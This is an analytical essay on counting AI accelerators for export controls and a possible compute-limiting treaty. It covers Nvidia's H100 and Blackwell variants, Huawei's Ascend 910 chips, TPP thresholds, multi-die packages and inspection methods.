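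In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a license to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The H20 had not changed and was still below every published threshold. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

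The bureau had imposed this requirement by letter, so other designers could not look up the exact limit. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Nvidia was preparing a card for China with a memory speed of 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under the new limit of 1,400. A maker can evidently design to an unpublished threshold if the government tells the maker what it is.

By then the policy had changed again. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licenses for the H20 would be granted, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. Nothing about the chip explains why the government considered it too dangerous to sell in April and acceptable in August. A government can run its own export policy this way, but treaty parties would need to know in advance how a product will count.

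### Counting transistors at the factory

A foundry may be unable to calculate a chip's TPP. It knows the manufacturing process and the die size, but the customer designed the circuits and may not describe them honestly. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this problem in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Officials now presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in the strict category and are designed for data centers, unless the foundry or packaging company overcomes that presumption.

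There were three ways to do so. The designer could be on the bureau's list of approved companies or have temporary authorization. Otherwise, either the foundry or an approved packaging company could confirm that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). They could estimate the number by multiplying the area of each die by the typical transistor density of the process. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, for example, a package would reach 30 billion with 300 square millimeters of silicon.

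The bureau also scheduled increases in the transistor limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory, to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The TPP thresholds have no such schedule, although the bureau acknowledged in 2023 that fixed parameters might need to be reevaluated over time. If a treaty's parties agreed on a schedule at the start, they would not have to renegotiate every time ordinary chips caught up with the limit.

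Transistor counts are a crude guide to AI performance because a large chip may not be built for AI, so honest designers need a way to avoid the presumption, such as the approved list. But a factory can check the count without trusting what the designer says the chip does. The presumption also resembles the CFE rule for personnel carriers, under which every version counted unless the parties had named it as an exception.

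In a notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave designers more time to apply for approval, until December 31, 2026. In November 2026 the bureau also removed some of the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

### Naming Huawei's chips

In May 2025 the bureau used a different method for Chinese accelerators. It warned companies worldwide that using certain chips could violate American export rules, because the makers had probably relied on American technology without the necessary license. It named three Huawei models, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

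Naming a model means nobody has to calculate anything or rely on the manufacturer's published specifications. This was useful because Huawei publishes fewer technical details than Nvidia does. Huawei also could not have taken a model off the list by lowering its speed by two percent. The bureau could name a product before outsiders knew how well it worked. According to press reports from a few weeks earlier, Huawei was still waiting for its first samples of the 910D.

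But Huawei could give an improved 910C a new name, or keep the old name for different hardware. The bureau partly guarded against renaming by describing its list as incomplete and applying the warning to other Chinese chips that met its numerical thresholds. The CFE Treaty's general definitions guarded against the same problem with tanks.

The guidance concerned how the chips came to be made and did not define types for counting. A treaty that also listed chips by name would have to include measurements for each one to detect changes in the hardware.

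### Thresholds fitted to existing products

In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. On January 15, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

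Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is much closer to the limits, with a TPP of about 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia had designed earlier products to fit the thresholds, but this time the government apparently chose thresholds to suit products it had already decided to allow.

The reason was also commercial. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". By TPP, the H200 is almost seven times as powerful as the H20, whose sales the government had stopped only nine months earlier. A government can express this kind of political decision as a threshold, but doing so does not keep the decision stable.

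The January rule nevertheless defines its terms more carefully than its predecessors. It measures memory speed, which the 2022 test left out. It also counts all traffic between a chip and its memory toward memory speed, unless that traffic already counts toward the links to other chips, so a designer cannot hide memory traffic by routing it through other connections.

#### An obstacle to special versions

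The bureau also made it hard to design another chip just for China. It said the policy covered chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. SALT II used a similar fixed date, comparing new missiles with those tested by May 1979.

The exporter must also show that the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau will be no more than half of the total already shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If a company has shipped 100,000 units for use in the United States, it can send up to 50,000 to China and Macau. The limit is zero for a chip it has never sold to American customers, so a new equivalent of the H20 would not qualify for the more lenient review.

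This works only if officials can tell whether the Chinese and American products are the same. The bureau identifies a product by five figures: TPP, memory speed, the speed of links to other chips, the amount of memory in the package, and peak power consumption at maximum TPP. The applicant must explain any change in the specifications since the model's launch. This is the closest the export rules come to a declaration of variants.

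But the bureau did not specify a tolerance for these figures. Suppose a maker sold Americans an accelerator with 132 computing blocks enabled and wanted to send China one with 130. Under a strict reading of the rule, the second would be a different product with no American sales. Officials might read the rule less strictly, but unlike missile inspectors, who had a set percentage, they have none to guide them.

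#### Tests by an outside laboratory

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample and confirm that the chips do not exceed the declared specifications. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in the exporter or the buyer, and the bureau can revoke the laboratory's qualification at any time.

Laboratory testing is a real improvement on relying on the maker's brochure. It resembles a New START exhibition, except that the laboratory tests performance as well as identity. Such testing would be harder to arrange in a treaty, because each side would have to accept a laboratory that the other could not influence. The laboratory would also have to check for adjustable settings, such as the H100 card's power limit.

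### From chips to computing power

Until late 2026, the export rules applied mostly to physical chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import certain accelerators could therefore rent them in another country.

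The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this practice in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The bureau defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 758 H200s.

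The bureau counts linked data centers together to stop operators from dividing the work among several sites. In 2023, it used performance density to counter a similar workaround. The new requirement also continues to apply after the sale. According to Morrison Foerster, a later owner may need a license to start serving such customers, even if it had no part in the original export.

The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. The exemption may be reasonable policy, but the same accelerators can train a language model, so an inspector would have to know what software was running to apply it. The public can comment on the rule until January 2027, and the bureau may still revise it.

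Of the American rules, this one looks most like treaty accounting, because it gives each chip a value and limits the sum. But the value is based only on TPP, so an H200 counts the same as an H100 despite its faster memory. The H20 apparently does not count, because the rule adds up only chips in the controlled categories and the H20's TPP is 32 points too low to qualify.

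## The Nvidia H100 family and revisions to a chip design

Nvidia's H100, H200, H800, H20 and GH200 all contain the same die, the GH100. Nvidia adapted the H800 and H20 to American export limits, and the GH200 joins the die to a general-purpose processor. The parties to a treaty would have to decide which of these products belong to the same type. Depending on their rule, they could count from one to eight types.

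### Nine products from one die

The computing rates below are in trillions of operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia advertises double these rates for most of the products, because it assumes the chip can skip zeros. SXM is the module for large servers, PCIe is the original plug-in card, and NVL is a plug-in card with more memory.

| Product | Computing blocks enabled | 16-bit rate | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Links to other accelerators (GB/s) |
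|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 132 | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H100 PCIe | 114 | 756 | 80 | 2,000 | 600 |
| H100 NVL | 132 | 835 | 94 | 3,900 | 600 |
| H200 SXM | 132 | 989 | 141 | 4,800 | 900 |
| H200 NVL | 132 | 835 | 141 | 4,800 | 900 |
| H800 SXM | 132 | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | no official figure | 148 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 |
| GH200 (96 GB) | 132 | 989 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 |
| GH200 (144 GB) | 132 | 989 | 144 | 4,900 | 900 |

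Most of the figures for the H100, H200 and GH200 come from Nvidia. Nvidia does not list the number of enabled blocks in the H200, but each version of the H200 matches the performance of the corresponding H100 in every number format, which implies 132 enabled blocks. AnandTech gives the same number for the GH200.

The H20 is the least well documented. In the forum thread *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a would-be buyer who couldn't find an official datasheet was only told to contact Nvidia's sales team. The H20 figures in the table match those in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, which Chiao (2023) compiled on a personal website.

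The name H100 covers more products than these three. The Spanish supercomputer MareNostrum 5 has 4,480 H100s, each with only 64 gigabytes of an older kind of memory, according to *HORSES3D-GPU* (2026), a study of fluid-simulation software. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) tested H100s with about as much memory as the NVL card but a memory speed of only 2,410 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also lists an H20-3e among the products one of its drivers supports, and the name suggests it has the H200's newer memory.

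### Sorting the family into types

The table below sorts the nine products by die design, by all the listed figures together, by computing rate alone, and, for comparison, by memory speed alone.

| What makes a new type | Types | Products that share a type |
|---|---|---|
| A different die design | 1 | all nine |
| A difference of over 5% in any listed figure | 8 | H200 SXM and GH200 (144 GB) |
| A difference of over 5% in computing rate | 4 | H100 SXM, H200 SXM, H800 and both GH200s; H100 NVL and H200 NVL |
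| A difference of over 5% in memory speed | 4 | H100 SXM and H800; H100 NVL, H20 and GH200 (96 GB); H200 SXM, H200 NVL and GH200 (144 GB) |

A rule based on die design would attribute the same value to an H20 as to an H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing rate.

With a five percent limit on every listed figure, almost every product would be its own type. Only the H200 SXM and the larger version of the GH200 would share an entry, even though the GH200 also contains a 72-core processor with up to 480 gigabytes of its own memory. The accelerator can use that memory too, and Nvidia advertises a total of up to 624 gigabytes. Whether this GH200 counts as an H200 therefore depends on which memory the treaty includes, much as Topol-M's status depended on how START measured a first stage.

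#### Why the H200 and the H20 change places

The H200 SXM counts as an H100 if types are defined by computing rate, and the H20 is a separate type. Defining types by memory speed instead would group the H20 with the H100 NVL, and the H200 would no longer count as an H100.

Both results make sense, because an accelerator can be limited either by how fast it calculates or by how fast its memory supplies data. Engineers combine the two limits in what they call the roofline model:

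**Attainable rate = the smaller of the peak computing rate and (memory speed × operations per byte)**

"Operations per byte" is the number of calculations a program does for each byte it reads from memory. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) puts the break-even point for the H100 NVL at about 214, which is 835 trillion operations per second divided by 3.9 trillion bytes per second. A program that does fewer operations per byte has to wait for the memory.

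At 20 operations per byte, as when a language model generates text for a few users at a time, the formula gives 67 trillion operations per second for the H100 SXM, 80 trillion for the H20 and 96 trillion for the H200. At 300 operations per byte, which is closer to training, the H100 and H200 both reach their peak of 989 trillion, while the H20 is limited to 148 trillion. The H20 is faster than the H100 SXM below about 44 operations per byte.

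SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, written before the H20 went into mass production, estimated that the H20 would outperform the H100 by more than 20 percent in running language models. That is close to the H20's 19 percent advantage in memory speed.

The H800 would count as the same type as the H100 SXM if types were defined by either computing rate or memory speed, because only its links to other chips are slower. Parties who cared about large training runs would have to list link speed separately.

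#### Datasheets as a baseline

Nvidia has revised its published figures, sometimes by more than five percent. An earlier datasheet (Nvidia, 2023) rated a pair of H100 NVL cards at 3,958 trillion 16-bit operations per second with zeros skipped, or 1,979 trillion per card, the same as the module. The current figure is 1,671 trillion per card, 16 percent lower. The dense rate of the H100 PCIe fell from 800 trillion in Nvidia's preliminary figures to 756 trillion, a drop of a little over five percent.

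These were probably corrections to the figures, not changes to the cards. But if the parties had applied a five percent rule to the datasheets, each correction would have created a new type. They would do better to exchange measured values, as the parties to missile treaties did at exhibitions.

### Binned or redesigned

A redesigned die needs new masks, but a maker can produce all the binned versions of a die from one set of masks. The maker can make these versions differ by fusing off blocks, setting limits in firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware), or choosing a lower clock speed. For a treaty that assigns values to chips, the main question is who could undo the change.

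#### Fuses

The H100 PCIe has 18 fewer enabled blocks than the H100 module. An owner can't realistically restore blocks that have been fused off, so the parties could give the PCIe version credit for the difference.

Two cards of the same model can differ in which blocks work. The GH100 groups its blocks into eight clusters, and Nvidia's specification for the H100 PCIe allows either seven or eight working clusters, with 114 working blocks in total. Inspectors should therefore compare the number of working blocks rather than their positions.

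A product with more working parts is also not always faster. The H100 NVL has more memory than the module and 60 megabytes of on-chip cache instead of 50, but it is slower at arithmetic.

Fusing permanently disables blocks on an individual die, but a state that controls the factory could use the same masks to make another batch with more blocks enabled. Credit for disabled blocks should therefore apply to accelerators that inspectors can check, not automatically to everything the state later makes under the same name.

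#### Clock settings

The H100 NVL has as many enabled blocks as the module but is rated 16 percent slower. Since the rated speed depends on the number of blocks and how fast they run, Nvidia must have assumed a lower clock speed for the NVL. The H100 PCIe is 24 percent slower than the module because it has about 14 percent fewer enabled blocks and those blocks run about 11 percent slower.

The clock speed depends largely on the accelerator's power limit. Nvidia allows up to 700 watts for the module, 400 for the NVL card and 350 for the PCIe card, and lists all three limits as configurable. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* tested H100s and H200s under a series of power caps, running each benchmark 50 times at each setting.

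The parties could remove the temptation to lower the cap for an inspection by ignoring clock speed. They could multiply the number of enabled blocks by the highest rate per block at which the maker sells the design, which is about 7.5 trillion operations per second for the GH100. An H100 NVL would then count as one module, and an H100 PCIe as 0.86 of a module instead of 0.76. This would be a little unfair to owners of cards that can't be cooled well enough to run at the module's speed.

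#### Firmware

If an accelerator accepts only firmware that its maker has approved, a limit set in firmware can be as hard for the buyer to remove as one set by a blown fuse. The maker could easily lift the firmware limit, even on cards already in use, but could not repair the fuse. Nvidia said in 2022 that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the export limit, and either a fuse or locked firmware could have made that true.

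This suggests different rules for imported and domestic accelerators. A state could reasonably get credit for a firmware limit that it can't remove from imported chips, but it should not get credit for a limit on chips made by its own companies, because it could order them to write an update that removes the limit.

### What an inspector could find out

Markings on the board and the package are the easiest evidence to collect and to fake. They show what the maker or owner claims the product is. The most useful marking would be a unique number for each unit, like those on missiles under New START.

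Software can read an accelerator's device number. In a driver list from openSUSE (2024), the SXM, PCIe and NVL versions of the H100 and the H800 have six different numbers. All six begin with 0x23, while those of the A100 and the A800 begin with 0x20, so the number seems to indicate both the family and the product. An inspector could use it to check thousands of accelerators in a day, provided that neither the maker nor the owner had falsified it.

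Benchmark results are harder to inflate than to lower. If an accelerator performs 900 trillion operations per second, its owner can't claim that it is an H20. But a slow result proves little, because the owner may have lowered the power cap, so a benchmark shows the chip's minimum capability, not its maximum. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports outside researchers' measurements of the delay and speed of each level of memory in an H800 PCIe card. An inspector could use similar tests to separate most of the products in the GH100 table.

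The tests have to cover the features that differ between variants. An inspector who tested only one H800 at a time, in 16-bit arithmetic, would mistake it for an H100. Testing the links between chips would reveal the difference, and testing 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations, might too. Nvidia's driver notes, *Version 535.216.03 (Linux)*, state that monitoring software may report lower use of the 64-bit units on the H800 because of the product's configuration.

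Imaging would help identify the die. X-rays can pass through a closed package and should show how many dies and memory stacks it contains. Silicon is partly transparent to infrared light, so an infrared microscope could show the die's layout from the back once the cooler is removed. An inspector with a reference image could probably distinguish a GH100 from a new design of the same size. The image would probably not reveal which blocks the maker had fused off, so the inspector would also have to run a benchmark.

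A laboratory could learn the most by opening a sample, stripping the die layer by layer and photographing each layer. In principle, it could find even a small change to the wiring by comparing the photographs with those of a reference die. This process destroys the accelerator and exposes the maker's design secrets, so the parties would probably agree to open only a few samples. Still, if five percent of a large stock contained the wrong die, 60 randomly chosen samples would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

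### The Blackwell mask change

A rule based on die design must also specify whether a corrected die counts as the same design. Nvidia's 2024 change to a Blackwell mask is a good test case because the company reported a physical change but no change in function.

Nvidia had already sent customers Blackwell samples when it disclosed the change, according to its *Q2FY25 CFO Commentary*. That October, Huang said that Blackwell "was functional" but that a design flaw had caused the low yield, and he called the flaw "100% Nvidia's fault", according to TechCentral. The Next Platform attributes most of a $908 million write-down in Q2FY25 to failed Blackwell parts, so Nvidia had a strong commercial reason for the change.

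If every new mask created a new type, the Blackwell repair would have created one, even though each working chip did the same work as before. Such a rule would also penalize honest makers for fixing mistakes. But if the parties accepted every change the maker called a repair, a state could hide a real improvement in a new stepping. Nvidia's statements are the only public evidence that Blackwell's function stayed the same.

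A reasonable compromise would be to keep a new stepping in its old type if the maker reported it and all declared values stayed within an agreed margin of the originals. Inspectors could test samples from before and after the change. Each new stepping would have to be compared with the original die, not the one before it, much as SALT II used missiles tested by a fixed date as its baseline. Blackwell's early customers may well have received samples made with the old mask, so the other parties could have had both versions to compare.

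Yield matters if the parties estimate production from the number of wafers a factory processes. If each wafer holds 60 dies and the yield rises from 50 to 75 percent, the factory gets 45 working dies from a wafer instead of 30, without introducing a new type. The maker should therefore report such a change to whoever monitors the factory, even if the list of types stays the same.

### From B200 to B300

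The B200 was the original Blackwell accelerator for large servers, and the B300, or Blackwell Ultra, followed it. According to Nvidia, each has two dies with a total of 208 billion transistors, and TSMC makes both with the same process. An inspector could not tell them apart by these facts alone.

But Nvidia changed how well the chip handles different number formats. Floating-point formats use some of their bits to store a number's scale, so they can represent very large and very small values, while integer formats store only whole numbers. Nvidia gives the following figures for boards with eight accelerators. All figures except memory are in thousands of trillions of operations per second, and the 8-bit and 16-bit rates include the gain from skipping zeros.

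| Measure | Eight B200s | Eight B300s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit floating point, without skipping zeros | 72 | 108 | +50% |
| 4-bit floating point, skipping zeros | 144 | 144 | none |
| 8-bit floating point | 72 | 72 | none |
| 16-bit floating point | 36 | 36 | none |
| 8-bit integer | 72 | 3 | −96% |
| 64-bit floating point | 0.296 | 0.010 | −97% |
| Memory (TB) | 1.4 | 2.1 | +50% |

So performance rose, fell or stayed level depending on the format. Even within the 4-bit format, the gain disappears if the parties count the operations saved by skipping zeros.

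Comparing a figure that includes the speedup from skipping zeros with one that doesn't can also show a gain that does not exist. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, a table shows 8-bit floating-point performance more than doubling from the B200 to the B300, from 4.5 to 10 thousand trillion operations per second, but only the B300 figure includes that speedup.

Binning can explain a loss in performance, but it can't easily explain the B300's 50 percent gain over the B200 in 4-bit arithmetic. Either Nvidia changed the circuits or the B200 had unused 4-bit capacity. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes the B300 as having the same architecture as the B200, with its matrix units rebalanced toward Nvidia's 4-bit format. By that description, the B300 is a redesign, though a much smaller one than the step from Hopper to Blackwell. A rule based on die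 layout would probably make the B300 a new type, and so would a five percent limit on changes in memory size. If the rule limited only changes in 16-bit computing rate, the B300 would count as a B200.

The B300 also comes in more than one version. Lockwood distinguishes the version for GB300 systems, which can draw up to 1,400 watts per accelerator, from the version on eight-accelerator boards. By the figures above, each B300 on such a board performs 13,500 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, while Nvidia gives 15,000 trillion for the chip in general. With a five percent limit, these two versions would also be separate types.

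#### Choosing a format

The choice of number format also determines how many H100s a B300 counts as. In 8-bit floating point, a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, the same as a B200. Nvidia claims a factor of 7.5 by comparing 4-bit arithmetic on the B300 with 8-bit arithmetic on the H100, which has no 4-bit format. A state with 100,000 B300s could therefore report either about 250,000 or 750,000 H100-equivalents.

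The American export rules give a figure in between. They use the format with the highest TPP, so the B300's 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second give it a TPP of 60,000, against 40,000 for the B200 and about 15,800 for the H100. By this measure, a B300 counts as 3.8 H100s. The formula gives a 4-bit operation half the weight of an 8-bit one, which seems too low if 4 bits are enough for the task. Nvidia says that when running a model, its 4-bit format is often within about one percent of the accuracy of 8-bit arithmetic. If that holds for a state's models, TPP understates how much useful work its B300s can do.

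Measuring performance in a single fixed number format would be simpler, but makers could then improve performance in other formats without affecting the count. If the parties had chosen a 16-bit format, the count would not have reflected the 50 percent gain in dense 4-bit arithmetic that came with Nvidia's B300. Nvidia had commercial reasons for this change, but a state could do the same thing to get around the treaty. Using the highest value across all formats, as the export rules do, would prevent this, as long as the parties can add new formats to the list.

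Software can also make up for reduced performance in one number format by using another. A B300 counts as only about a fiftieth of an H100 when measured by its 64-bit hardware rate. But programmers can split a 64-bit calculation into many 8-bit ones and combine the results, a method called the Ozaki scheme. In the version that Matsuoka analyzes, about 37 8-bit operations replace one 64-bit operation. The B300's 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second would allow up to 135 trillion 64-bit ones, about twice the H100's hardware rate.

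That is a theoretical ceiling, and some programs would fall well short of it. But Nvidia added this kind of emulation to its mathematics library in October 2025, and for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, it lists both an emulated 64-bit rate of about 200 trillion and a hardware rate of 33 trillion. The parties would have to specify which rate counts. Otherwise, a software update could change an accelerator's value without any change to the chip.

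## Packages that hold several dies, from Blackwell to the Ascend 910C

An H100 has one compute die in one package, so counting dies or packages gives the same total. A B300 has two compute dies in one package, so the parties to a treaty would have to decide whether it counts as one unit or two. Their choice would also determine how the treaty applies when a maker puts old dies into a new package, as Huawei did when it combined two dies of an earlier accelerator to make the Ascend 910C.

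### Why makers join dies

The H100's die is already close to the largest that lithography machines can print in one exposure, so makers fit more computing power into a package by placing several dies side by side. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, explains that the dies and memory stacks sit on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring but no working circuits. The thousands of connections are short, so they carry far more data than wires across a circuit board. Nvidia joins two large dies and eight memory stacks this way in Blackwell.

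Smaller dies also waste less silicon, because the share of dies without a defect falls exponentially as the dies get larger. If a process leaves an average of one fatal defect per 500 square millimeters, about 26 percent of 665-square-millimeter dies would be free of defects, compared with 45 percent of 400-square-millimeter dies. Those are roughly the sizes of the dies in the 910C and in its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose the smaller size because it now depends more on SMIC, a Chinese foundry with a less mature process than TSMC's.

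### From one compute die to eight

The two dies in a B200 or B300 work together as one accelerator. In August 2025, news reports described a version for China, the B30A, with only one die. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Develops China-Focused Blackwell AI Chip* (2025) summarized a Reuters report that put its computing power at about half the B300's. According to Tom's Hardware, the B30A would also have had half the memory, 144 gigabytes. Jensen Huang said the decision was up to the US government (Fortune, 2025).

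If the reports were accurate, the B30A would have a TPP of about 30,000, above the limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review of sales to China. Leaving out a die would not lower the performance density, since it would halve both TPP and die area.

Export thresholds apply to each chip, so they give makers a reason to build smaller packages. A cap on the number of packages would give them a reason to build larger ones, because a state with 50,000 B300s could do as much arithmetic as one with 100,000 B30As while using half the allowance.

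Huawei moved from one die to two with the Ascend 910C. Tech.co's *New Huawei AI Chip Ships to Chinese Customers as Soon as May* reports that the chip combines two 910B processors and has twice the computing power of one, and quotes Reuters calling it "an architectural evolution rather than a technological breakthrough". TrendForce cites an analyst's estimate of about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly four-fifths of an H100's rate.

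The same analyst reported that the 910C has two interposers, which Huawei connected through the organic base of the package. A 910C would count as two packages if a treaty defined a package as everything on one interposer, but as one if the treaty defined it as a single sealed unit.

AMD's MI300X has eight small compute dies, stacked on four larger ones that handle memory and communication. AMD rates it at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 1.32 times the H100's rate. The owner can use software to divide an MI300X into as many as eight devices, so an inspector who relied on software to count accelerators could find one or eight in the same package.

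The parties would also have to say which dies count. Tom's Hardware lists the original Ascend 910 as having one compute die, one input/output die, four memory stacks and two dummy dies that only make the package uniform. An inspector who left out the memory could count one die, two or four.

### What a cap of 100,000 units would allow

The table shows how much computing power a state could own under a cap of 100,000 units if it used only one product. The values in H100-equivalents are based on TPP. The B30A's value is half the B300's and the 910B's is half the 910C's, in line with the reports.

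| Product | Compute dies per package | H100-equivalents per package | Total H100-equivalents if the cap counts packages | Total H100-equivalents if the cap counts compute dies | Packages allowed if the cap counts H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| B200 | 2 | 2.5 | 250,000 | 125,000 | 40,000 |
| B300 | 2 | 3.8 | 380,000 | 190,000 | 26,000 |
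| B30A | 1 | 1.9 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 53,000 |
| Ascend 910B | 1 | 0.40 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 250,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 2 | 0.81 | 81,000 | 40,000 | 123,000 |
| Ascend 950 | 2 | 0.5 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| MI300X | 8 | 1.32 | 132,000 | 16,500 | 76,000 |

Under a cap on packages, a state that used B300s would have 9.5 times as much computing power as one that used 910Bs. A cap on dies would not narrow the range, since a state with B300s would then have more than eleven times as much as one with MI300Xs. This is because AMD happened to divide the MI300X's compute into small dies.

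Counting dies removes the advantage of repackaging. A given number of dies adds up to the same total whether they are packaged as B30As or B300s, and the same is true of the 910B and the 910C.

A cap on silicon area would produce a smaller range, at least for the products with known die sizes. If the parties capped compute silicon at the amount in 100,000 H100s, a state could have about 61,000 910Cs, worth 50,000 H100-equivalents. If a Blackwell die measures about 800 square millimeters, the state could instead have about 51,000 B300s, worth 193,000 H100-equivalents, which is still almost four times as much.

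### Nvidia's NVL144 becomes the NVL72

Nvidia has changed what it counts as a GPU (graphics processing unit), its usual term for an accelerator. Its main Blackwell rack, the NVL72, is named for its 72 packages, each with two dies. In March 2025, Huang announced that the rack for the next generation, Rubin, would be called the NVL144. It would still hold 72 packages, but from then on Nvidia would count each die as a GPU.

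Huang called the earlier practice of treating a two-die Blackwell as one GPU "wrong" because it "screws up all the link nomenclature", according to Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. He added that how Nvidia packaged the dies "could change from time to time", which is also a reasonable argument for counting dies in a treaty. SemiAnalysis predicted that the new count would be "annoying for everyone to understand".

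In the Huawei keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) said a planned system of 8,192 Ascend 950DTs would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's NVL144. But he counted packages for Huawei and used the new count of dies for Nvidia. Counting packages for both gives a ratio of about 114, so Xu understated Huawei's lead by half.

By January 2026, Nvidia had gone back to the name NVL72. Dion Harris, a senior director at the company, said it was "just being consistent" with Blackwell, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server* (2026). Nvidia also edited an older blog post, calling the correction a "branding change". The post still mentions 576 GPUs in a rack of Rubin Ultra, the version planned to follow Rubin. That figure counts dies, so the page now counts GPUs both by package and by die.

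The older names then took on new meanings. In 2025, NVL576 meant one rack with 144 packages of four dies each, as heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that NVL144 now meant a rack with 144 Rubin Ultra packages, and NVL576 meant eight connected racks with 72 packages each. A state that declared one "NVL576" would therefore have 144 packages under the 2025 meaning and 576 under the 2026 meaning.

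The number of dies in a Rubin Ultra may have changed as well. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* describes an unofficial report that Nvidia has cut it from four to two because the larger package was too hard to make. Each package would then have the same name but be about half as powerful. According to Wccftech, analysts think Nvidia is moving some of the assembly from the package to the circuit board. Two smaller packages could then replace one large one. If a treaty counted packages, it would count two units instead of one, but if it counted dies, it would count four in both cases.

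Nvidia has kept the name NVL72 for now. It said in its results of November 17, 2026, that it had begun shipping the Rubin version (TMTPost). Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that Nvidia is shipping more than 1,000 of these racks a month and converts that to 72,000 GPUs. At this rate, Nvidia would reach a cap of 100,000 packages in about six weeks and a cap of 100,000 dies in about three.

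### Is the 910C a new type?

Under a rule based on die design, the 910C would be the same type as the 910B, since Huawei could use the same dies in both, but a five percent limit on a package's computing rate would clearly make it a new type.

Neither answer is satisfactory by itself. If the 910C counted as the same type as the 910B and kept its value, a state with 100,000 910Cs would report 40,000 H100-equivalents but have 81,000. If the 910C counted as a new type and the treaty set a quota on new types, the state would use up an entry on a product with no new compute silicon. Joining two existing dies takes real work, but much less than designing a new die.

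The parties could avoid the first problem by giving a value to each die instead of each package. This works for the 910C because it delivers about 0.8, almost exactly twice the 0.4 given to each of its two 910B dies. It would work less well if a maker ran the joined dies at lower speeds to keep the package cool.

The dies also differ from one another. SemiAnalysis's figures for Huawei's production include dies from both TSMC and SMIC, which use different processes and so need different masks. If every new mask set created a new type, two 910Cs with the same speed could belong to different types.

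#### Dies made before a treaty

A maker can store dies for years before it packages them. TSMC made Ascend dies for companies that were secretly buying for Huawei, in violation of American export controls. SemiAnalysis puts the total at more than 2.9 million and calls the stock a "die bank" that Huawei could use for either the 910B or the 910C. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, that the number was above two million, enough for a million 910Cs (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*).

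If a treaty that counted only finished accelerators had entered into force while two million of these dies were in storage, Huawei's stock would have counted as zero. Packaged as 910Cs, the same dies would have amounted to about 810,000 H100-equivalents, eight times a cap of 100,000. A ban on making new dies would not have prevented this, because Huawei already had them.

An exemption for anything made before the treaty would be even riskier if it depended on when the die was made, because a state could keep assembling exempt accelerators until its stock of dies ran out. If it depended on the date of packaging, the state would have a reason to package all its dies in the last months before the deadline. The parties could avoid both problems by declaring unpackaged dies at the start and counting them against the cap, or by sealing them in monitored storage.

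They would still have to find the dies. A million 910Cs fill a lot of servers, but two million bare dies of 665 square millimeters have a combined area of only 1,330 square meters and can be packed tightly. The foundry's records would probably be better evidence than a search, but in this case the foundry did not know who its real customer was.

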